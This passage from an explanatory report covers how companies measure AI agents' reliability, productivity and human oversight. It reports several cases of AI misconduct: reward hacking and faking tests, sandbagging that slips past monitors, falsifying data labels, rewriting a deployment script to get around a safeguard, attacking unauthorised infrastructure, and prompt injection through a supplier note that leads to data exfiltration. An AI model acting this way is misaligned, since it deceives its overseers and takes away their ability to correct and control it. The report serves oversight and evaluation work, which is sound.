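A company can also test the system on work that staff have already done, such as 300 old claims with approved summaries. The test is easy to repeat after every model update, but old cases may not resemble new ones. The contract tool that misread an unfamiliar template as "no discount" could have scored perfectly on contracts that used the previous template.

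A third option is to have another AI model grade each output against a list of criteria. The model can grade all 50,000 summaries, but it may give longer outputs higher scores even when they are no better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a correction for length in HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the deduction lowers its score from 57.2 to 51.8. Without such a correction, an insurer's quality score could rise just because the agent wrote longer summaries.

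### Measures for software

Software teams have more automatic measures, because programs can test other programs. When someone proposes a change to the code, an automated workflow typically builds the software and runs a set of tests:

success rate = workflow runs that finish without failing ÷ all runs

CircleCI (2026), which sells a service for running these workflows, reported a success rate on main branches (the shared version of a team's code) of 70.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 76.7% in the second. The company recommends 90%. A higher rate could mean better code, weaker tests or agents that have learned to satisfy the tests. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's newsletter, reported a further recovery by August. It also reported more validation in each workflow, which makes weaker tests a less likely explanation.

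Tests run before customers use the new code. Two other measures cover what happens afterwards, and both come from DORA, a research programme on software delivery. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, gives their definitions, which amount to:

change fail rate = deployments that cause a failure in production ÷ all deployments

deployment rework rate = unplanned deployments to fix bugs ÷ all deployments

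If a team deploys new code into live use 200 times in a month, and 8 of those deployments cause failures and 20 are unplanned repairs, its change fail rate is 4% and its rework rate is 10%. Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* recommends watching the rework rate in particular as an early warning of trouble with AI-assisted development.

Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* also used 4% as the industry benchmark when assessing more than 500 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. AI wrote 52.7% of their code. Change fail rates were volatile, and some companies' rates rose or fell by about three percentage points. Reock works for DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, and the sample consists of its customers.

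Some of that volatility is probably chance. A team that deploys 100 times a quarter with a true failure rate of 4% could easily have one failure in one quarter and seven in the next. Reock saw the same pattern before companies adopted AI, but with smaller swings.

The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays the same. If a company doubles its deployments from 1,000 to 2,000 and keeps its failure rate at 4%, its customers experience 80 failures instead of 40. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the increase in code changes led Spotify to review its controls on quality and reliability.

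All these measures are good at catching recurring incompetence. If the insurer's agent gets 2% of summaries wrong, a random sample of 500 is almost certain to contain some mistakes, and a reviewer who finds the same misread clause in six summaries can guess the cause. If a model update raises the error rate to 6%, the next sample will almost certainly show the increase. The company can detect these problems without knowing why the system fails. Staff have no reason to hide a bad result if nobody blames them for it.

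The measures miss misconduct that doesn't introduce errors into the output, such as the finance agent's accurate but unauthorised corrections. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to deploy emergency changes from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so the model rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. If a deployment like this works, it lowers the company's change fail rate.

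### Looking for 20 flaws in 50,000 outputs

Random samples are also poor at finding rare flaws. Imagine that the insurer's agent deliberately distorts 20 of its 50,000 summaries, and that the claims handler reads 1% of the total. Each distorted summary has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that the handler draws at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

To raise this to 95%, the handler would have to read about 14% of the summaries, or nearly 7,000 a month. Repeated sampling also helps, because if the agent distorts 20 summaries every month, a year's samples have about a 91% chance of including at least one.

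When the sample includes a deliberate flaw, the handler still has to recognise it as deliberate. At an ordinary error rate of 2%, the sample already contains about ten honest mistakes. A summary that leaves out a key medical report looks the same whether the agent overlooked the report or suppressed it. The handler would probably correct the summary and record an eleventh error, raising the rate from 2% to 2.2%, well within normal monthly variation.

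The insurer can improve its odds by sampling more heavily from the claims where it expects flaws. Perhaps only 2,000 of the claims are large enough to be worth distorting. If all 20 flaws are among them and the handler takes all 500 summaries from that group, the chance of drawing at least one flaw is over 99%. But this depends on guessing correctly where the flaws are, and the handler still has to tell a distortion from a mistake.

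Checking a small sample of outputs can miss rare misconduct. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, Apollo Research gave it a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and when asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. An auditor who checked ten random runs from each model would almost certainly have caught Sol falsifying labels, but would have had less than a 2% chance of catching Astra.

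### Why cheating improves the score

A company that looks for trouble only in falling pass rates will miss successful cheating, which raises the pass rate instead of lowering it as ordinary mistakes do.

Two hypothetical coding agents each receive 100 tasks and can solve 70 of them. The first reports that it could not solve the remaining 30, while the second fakes its way past the tests on 20 of them. The honest agent scores 70% and the dishonest one 90%, so a manager who compares only these scores will choose the dishonest one. If the company also uses the scores to train its agents, it directly rewards the faking.

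*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how coding agents pass tests without properly solving the problem. Some write code that recognises the file names, sample inputs or expected answers in the tests they can see. Others search online for the published solution. In a milder case, an agent repairing Carbon, a library for handling dates, shaped its logic around the settings in a visible test. Such a repair might fail under other settings, and the error would surface only when a customer used them.

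*ImpossibleBench* (2025), whose tasks an agent can pass only by breaking a rule, found that leading models cheated frequently and that stronger models generally cheated more. If a company's pass rate rises after it upgrades its model, the cause may therefore be more skill, more cheating or both.

A more recent experiment by OpenAI shows that the trend can reverse. ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises in which a model breaks into a target to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI selected some of the hardest and hid a second flag in the equipment that ran them, which the models were not authorized to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this equipment in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts. A scoring program that accepted either flag would have given Sol credit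 for every successful break-in and could easily have ranked it far above Astra.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring Astra's result is. OpenAI says its training penalises cheating in general but did not include hidden flags designed to match this test, so the good behaviour carried over to an unfamiliar situation. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, said in remarks quoted by Transformer that a drop from a high rate to almost zero suggested OpenAI had suppressed specific behaviours without fixing what drove them.

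A test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives Greenblatt's view some support. The institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. More explicit instructions against using the internet cut this to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it may behave differently when the targets are real.

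### When maintainers read code that passed its tests

Even without cheating, passing the tests is a lower standard than doing the job. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the difference using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An automated grader tests each proposed solution, or patch.

METR recruited four people who maintain three of these projects and asked them to review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch into their project and, if not, why. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model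 with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's, and they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches didn't fix the problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

For a company that reports a test pass rate to its directors, the relevant result is that experts who knew the code found many faults that the tests had missed. The study does not show that half of AI-written code is unusable, because the newest model in it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer normally would. The rejected patches were also not necessarily attempts to cheat.

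Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject a different one that works just as well. METR looked for this problem in a small set of patches that had failed the grader, and found a valid solution for only one of 27 problems. So on this benchmark, the tests were much more likely to be too lenient than too strict.

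### Deliberate underperformance

One form of concealed sabotage is deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do it to appear less capable in a safety test, or to hold back a project while appearing to help. The company's error rate counts the poor work correctly, but the company mistakes the cause and looks for a more skilful model or a better prompt.

OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, to test whether the company would notice. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. An evaluator who saw only the second figure would think the model was moderately knowledgeable. OpenAI could identify the deliberate errors because it had also asked the same questions without the instruction. An ordinary company has no such baseline, so it doesn't know how well the model could have done.

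OpenAI then checked whether its monitors would flag the deliberate failures. The monitor it uses on work by its staff and models caught almost none of the failures on the multiple-choice questions, even when Astra had no instruction to hide them. On 50 software tasks, it caught fewer than half of the failures, and only 2.1% when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. A specialised monitor that read the model's written reasoning also missed most failures when Astra had that instruction. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

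These results show what Astra can do when told to, but they don't show that it underperforms of its own accord. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says they come largely from tests in which the company pushed the model to evade its monitors. The AI Security Institute looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research and found none. But Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks. The institute's result is better evidence than one employee's concern, although a model good at hiding its underperformance could also have passed the test.

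### Hidden tests, independent graders and second measures

Companies can keep some tests hidden from the agent, have someone independent grade the work, and compare several measures instead of relying on one score. There is good evidence that these checks expose some kinds of gaming.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a simple version of the idea. The experimenters trained four small AI models on 1,461 programming problems and rewarded solutions that passed a leaky evaluator, a grading program that the models could trick. A strict evaluator graded the same solutions but had no effect on the reward. The difference between the pass rates shows how much of the apparent success fails a harder check:

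gap = pass rate under the leaky evaluator − pass rate under the strict evaluator

A strict evaluator that caught every fake would give both of the coding agents described earlier a score of 70%. The gap would be zero for the honest agent and 20 points for the dishonest one. A company using this method has to keep the strict score out of training and out of any target the agent works towards, or the agent may learn to game that score too.

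A gap doesn't prove cheating, since the AI patches in METR's study had a large gap and many of its causes were ordinary shortcomings. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gets more conclusive evidence by leaving the solution or the held-out tests in a hidden location and recording whether the agent opens them. Every recorded case is real cheating, but an agent can also cheat without opening either, so the measured rate is a lower bound.

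Hidden tests also have to check something that the visible ones don't. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents 30 large projects, from file readers to operating system kernels, with visible tests for each feature. Some agents built features that passed individually but couldn't share data. Others stored the expected answers in a lookup table instead of writing the real program. A test that used two features together might expose the first problem, which more tests of single features could miss.

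A second measure can also help outside software. If the customer-service agent closes 98% of complaints within a day but 40% of the customers write again within a week, a manager has a good reason to read the closed complaints. The companies in Reock's data have a similar reason to investigate, because their developers rated their code as easier to maintain but were less confident that their changes wouldn't break anything. Neither measure identifies the cause, but a company that tracked only maintainability would not have known to look for one.

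Hidden tests and independent graders are weakest against deliberate underperformance. An agent that does equally badly on visible and hidden tests produces no gap, and an independent grader will correctly judge the work poor. Comparing the agent with another model would help if that model were performing at full ability. In OpenAI's test, however, GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when it was told to underperform, so an evaluator comparing the two models' reduced scores would have found no difference.

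## Adoption and productivity figures

Companies often report adoption and productivity figures alongside their safety claims, as BNY did when it listed its digital employees in its shareholder letter. The usual figures are active users, prompts or tokens used, hours saved, and output per worker.

### Where the figures come from

Software logs count users, prompts and tokens automatically and usually accurately, but an "active user" could be someone who runs agents all day or someone who opened a chatbot once in the past month. Readers also misinterpret the figures. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* describes an online post claiming that 80% of the company's engineers had switched to agents. The real figure was that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (added to its shared codebase) in May 2026, which doesn't show how many engineers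 use agents.

Figures for hours saved usually come from staff, who estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. Figures for output per worker usually come from before-and-after comparisons. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the company produces more code per person, closes more sales per representative and processes more contracts than before. They also followed individual employees and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The rise therefore can't be explained by the most productive people being the most eager to adopt AI, but it could also reflect other changes over the same period, such as customers becoming more willing to buy.

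A randomised trial deals with this problem by randomly assigning which tasks people do with AI. Such trials are expensive, and the best-known series, by METR, has become harder to run as AI has improved.

### METR's 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 real tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Dubach (2026) calls this design the most credible test of AI coding tools up to that point.

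Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had reduced the time by 20%, so Dubach (2026) puts the gap between perception and reality at 39 percentage points.

An error of this size can lead a company to count hours as saved when they were lost. Suppose an employee spends 15 hours a week on tasks with AI and believes, like the developers, that it cuts the time by 20%. The employee reports saving 3.75 hours. If AI actually makes the tasks take 19% longer, they would have taken 12.6 hours without it, and the employee has lost 2.4 hours.

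The AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown METR found is out of date. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, although METR measured it in only 16 people.

### Measurement in 2026

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they completed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit.

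The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20, which are the tasks where AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to tell how long they had spent on each task.

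In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately how AI changed the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimate for value was 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR worded the question. A company with these results could therefore advertise a 200% gain by citing speed or a 40% gain by citing the lower estimate for value.

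METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had given at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Measuring speed on one activity can also mislead. Dubach puts writing code at 25–35% of software development. If the share is 30% and AI doubles the speed of coding, the whole job takes only 15% less time.

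Even testing the models directly has become harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. A count of tokens or finished documents would have included all of these evaluations as output.

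### What AI developers publish about their own acceleration

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives the November figure as 5.7. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that repeats a failing command for eight hours counts the same as one that finds a serious bug.

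OpenAI also measures success on tasks with a known outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The company warns that the overall pace of research probably won't increase as much as these individual figures.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements: how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates computing power. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how the company made the first measurement. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude examined how staff and agents had done them, and a separate Claude model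 rated each kind of work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised.

This measure is more informative than a token count because it describes how people and agents divide the work. But Claude both gathered the evidence and graded it, so the same bias could distort both steps. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks.

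The third measurement includes the share of computing power that goes to safety research. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so a low share doesn't prove neglect. METR had planned to verify the allocation, but Pistillo and colleagues report that the check was dropped from the assessment's scope midway.

Researchers disagree about how much acceleration such figures imply. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

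METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better evidence. Its main estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

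Productivity figures are relevant to safety when a developer argues that its model is too weak to automate research and that the risks of automated research are therefore low. Anthropic used a staff survey to support this argument in a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. A review by METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

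A similar dispute followed a reported fourfold gain in staff productivity from Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up people's work fivefold would be enough. The reported gain is far below Anthropic's threshold but close to Redwood's, so it is much less reassuring if Redwood's guess is right.

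### How output can rise while oversight falls

Agents produce more when they don't have to wait for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues instead give Anthropic's 80% figure as the share of session time that Claude spends waiting. If that is right, Claude could do up to five times as much work in the same time if it never had to wait.

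Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all of their agents' output, so reading more of it isn't an easy alternative.

Companies can present a loss of oversight as a gain in productivity. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports that Claude could chain 21 actions without human input, up from 10 six months earlier. Engineers spent less time steering Claude, but Claude also took about twice as many steps before a person looked at what it was doing.

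An invented example shows how far output and safety can diverge. A company has ten agents, and each task takes two hours of work plus two hours of waiting for approvals. In a month of 20 eight-hour days, the agents finish 400 tasks. They exceed their authority in 1% of tasks, and human approvers spot half of these cases.

The company then stops requiring approvals and lets the agents run day and night over the same 20 days. Staff check one finished task in 20 and still spot half of the overreach in the tasks they check.

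| Average per month | With approvals | Without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 400 | 2,400 |
| Tasks with overreach | 4 | 24 |
| Overreach caught | 2 | 0.6 |
| Overreach missed | 2 | 23.4 |

Output per worker rises sixfold and the number of known incidents falls, so a dashboard of these two figures would show improvement. But the number of missed cases rises almost twelvefold, even though the agents are no more likely to misbehave on any given task. Staff find the other cases only after the agent has acted. A good automated monitor could make up for the lost approvals, but the productivity figure would be the same with or without one.

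Usage can also fall while a company is making its research safer. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions. The computing power it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply. A director who treated usage as a sign of success would have mistaken this for a bad month.

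Productivity figures can include misconduct as work, as with the customer-service agent's holding replies. An agent that has to produce more code can write a longer version of the same program or split one change into five.

### Signals in usage logs

Usage logs are more helpful when a company looks for unexplained activity. An unauthorised agent has to run on somebody's computers, so it may show up in the computing bill even if the monitor misses it. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. Computing records might have shown that those deployments existed, even though the monitor could not have read what happened in them.

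A company can look for such activity by subtracting the computing it can trace to known tasks from the total on its bill. If the monthly bill is $1 million and the company can trace 97% of it, $30,000 is unexplained. At OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The unexplained $30,000 could therefore cover 50 days of activity at the median researcher's level, and one extra agent would be very hard to notice in the total.

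Large changes in computing use often have innocent causes. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2% because researchers used the spare capacity for other work. An analyst who saw only the increase might have suspected a runaway process. A legitimate project can also be very large. OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

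Activity at odd hours is a weaker signal. If an employee's account sends hundreds of prompts at three in the morning, an intruder may be using it, or an agent may have started work nobody asked for. But the employee may also have left an agent working overnight or be travelling in another time zone. Some people also use work tools for their own projects. Anthropic (2026) found that use of Claude Code shifts at weekends from tasks such as debugging and data storage towards designing AI agents. Activity at odd hours will become an even weaker signal as more companies run agents overnight on purpose.

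An agent that keeps running after its task has ended is more suspicious, because the company can compare the task record with the agent's activity log. If a manager closed the task at 5 p.m. and the agent was still opening files at 9 p.m., someone should find out why. The agent may have exceeded its instructions, or an outsider may have given it a new job. It may also have failed to shut down after a crash, or a colleague may have asked for one more change without reopening the task.

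These signals work best for misbehaviour that uses a lot of computing, such as an agent that starts many copies of itself or a hijacked agent that does an outsider's work for days. The finance agent's unauthorised corrections to the ledger would take only a few seconds. An agent that secretly left test cases out of a comparison might use less computing than one that ran them all.

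## Human approval and override rates

An agent that waits for a person's approval gets less done, but the person may stop an action that a usage log would record only afterwards. Companies count three forms of this oversight:

- **Approval before an action.** The agent pauses and asks permission, for example to run a command or send a file. The approval rate is the number of requests approved divided by the number made.
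- **Review afterwards.** A person checks finished work and can change or reverse it. The override rate is the number of outputs changed or reversed divided by the number reviewed.
- **Intervention.** The agent works until a person stops it, because of an alert or because the person is watching. The interruption rate is the share of the agent's turns (stretches of uninterrupted work) that a person cuts short.

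*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that approval systems differ in how much each request covers. An agent might ask once for permission to reorganise a folder, or ask separately for each of the folder's 300 files. Two companies with equally careful staff can therefore report very different numbers of approvals.

### How common human oversight is

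ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 professionals in 2026. Of these, 36% said people at their organisations approve most AI actions beforehand, 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said people intervene only when alerted to a possible problem. Another 20% did not know how people oversee AI decisions at their organisations, even though many respondents work in audit, governance or security.

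The poll also asked how quickly organisations could halt an AI system during a security incident. Of the respondents, 56% did not know, 32% thought it would take an hour at most, and 7% thought it would take longer. ISACA found that only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI.

*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) covers a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology professionals, in which 63% said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention. But "intervention" could mean anything from a careful review to a single click.

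Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how closely they review agents' actions. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%). Reviewing the code doesn't make up for approving actions without close review, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the code it delivers. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited agents' actions.

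Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the results can't show whether awareness changes behaviour.

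### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic has published data on how users respond when its coding agent asks for permission. In figures from August 2026, users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that people saw. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows certain commands. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions, such rules allow 300 of them, and the user approves 97 of the other 100. The approval rate would be 97%, even though the user was asked about only a quarter of the actions.

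People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks users move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

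The reasons users interrupted only partly support this. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of this is ordinary steering, and a user who often corrects the agent's approach may still overlook a command that reads someone else's password.

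A fall in interventions is also ambiguous. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude probably needed less help, but interventions would also have fallen if staff had stopped paying attention. Override rates have the same problem, since they fall both when a system makes fewer mistakes and when reviewers miss more of them.

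### A careful reviewer and a careless one

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 5, for an approval rate of 99.5%. A careless reviewer who approves everything has a rate of 100%, just half a percentage point higher, despite stopping none of the harmful requests.

People also refuse harmless requests, which hides even this small difference. At Anthropic's 97% approval rate, users refuse 30 of every 1,000 requests. Those 30 could include all 5 harmful ones or none of them, because a user may refuse a command just to try another approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems let users reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach, and they caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather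 than a settled preference.

A company can measure attention directly by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests among the real ones:

catch rate = planted requests refused ÷ planted requests shown

Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier that replaces human approval in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

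The table applies these catch rates to the example of 1,000 requests. Every row except the last assumes that the reviewer approves every harmless request.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests approved, out of 5 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 99.5% |
| Catches 89%, like the classifier | 0.6 | 99.6% |
| Catches 13.6%, like the testers | 4.3 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 5 | 100% |
| Refuses 5 harmless requests and no others | 5 | 99.5% |

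Anthropic's results also show that a second check can add little. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones may be harder to recognise. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about hijacking.

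Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Data protection authorities already recommend testing reviewers. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, suggests tracking the error detection rate as well as override frequency. It also recommends regularly injecting simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. *Human review*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an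 option. A company that runs such tests should also count how often reviewers refuse harmless requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is too much trust in a machine's suggestion, even when other information contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Refusing an approval request can also take more effort than approving it, because approving takes one click and refusing may mean finding another way to do the task.

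In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two others, and contained a defect that the checks missed in the remaining two. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

Programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. In 79% of the cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company would learn little by asking its reviewers whether they were sure. Time spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

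The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Seeing the agent fail may have made people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests that planted errors could help keep reviewers attentive if someone tells them afterwards what they missed.

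### Which of the four behaviours an approver would stop

Human approval is best suited to preventing overreach, where an agent goes beyond its task, because the agent has to ask before it acts, but people often approve the overreach anyway. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of them overreaching. Participants who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching ones, or 40%. They were much more willing to accept overreach that looked helpful, approving 88% of requests to call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling.

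An approver also has to understand what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If the finance agent asked to "update the ledger", the approver might not realise that it was using an administrator's password.

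Hijacking can be harder to stop because each step may look acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request gives no sign that the agent is about to break the user's rule.

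In their experiment, 80 people made 960 decisions about requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four kinds of approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The same, with exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
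| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain because the difference from the full log could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. A program that reads the agent's whole trajectory could look for such chains, but the quality of the summary people see depends on the program that writes it.

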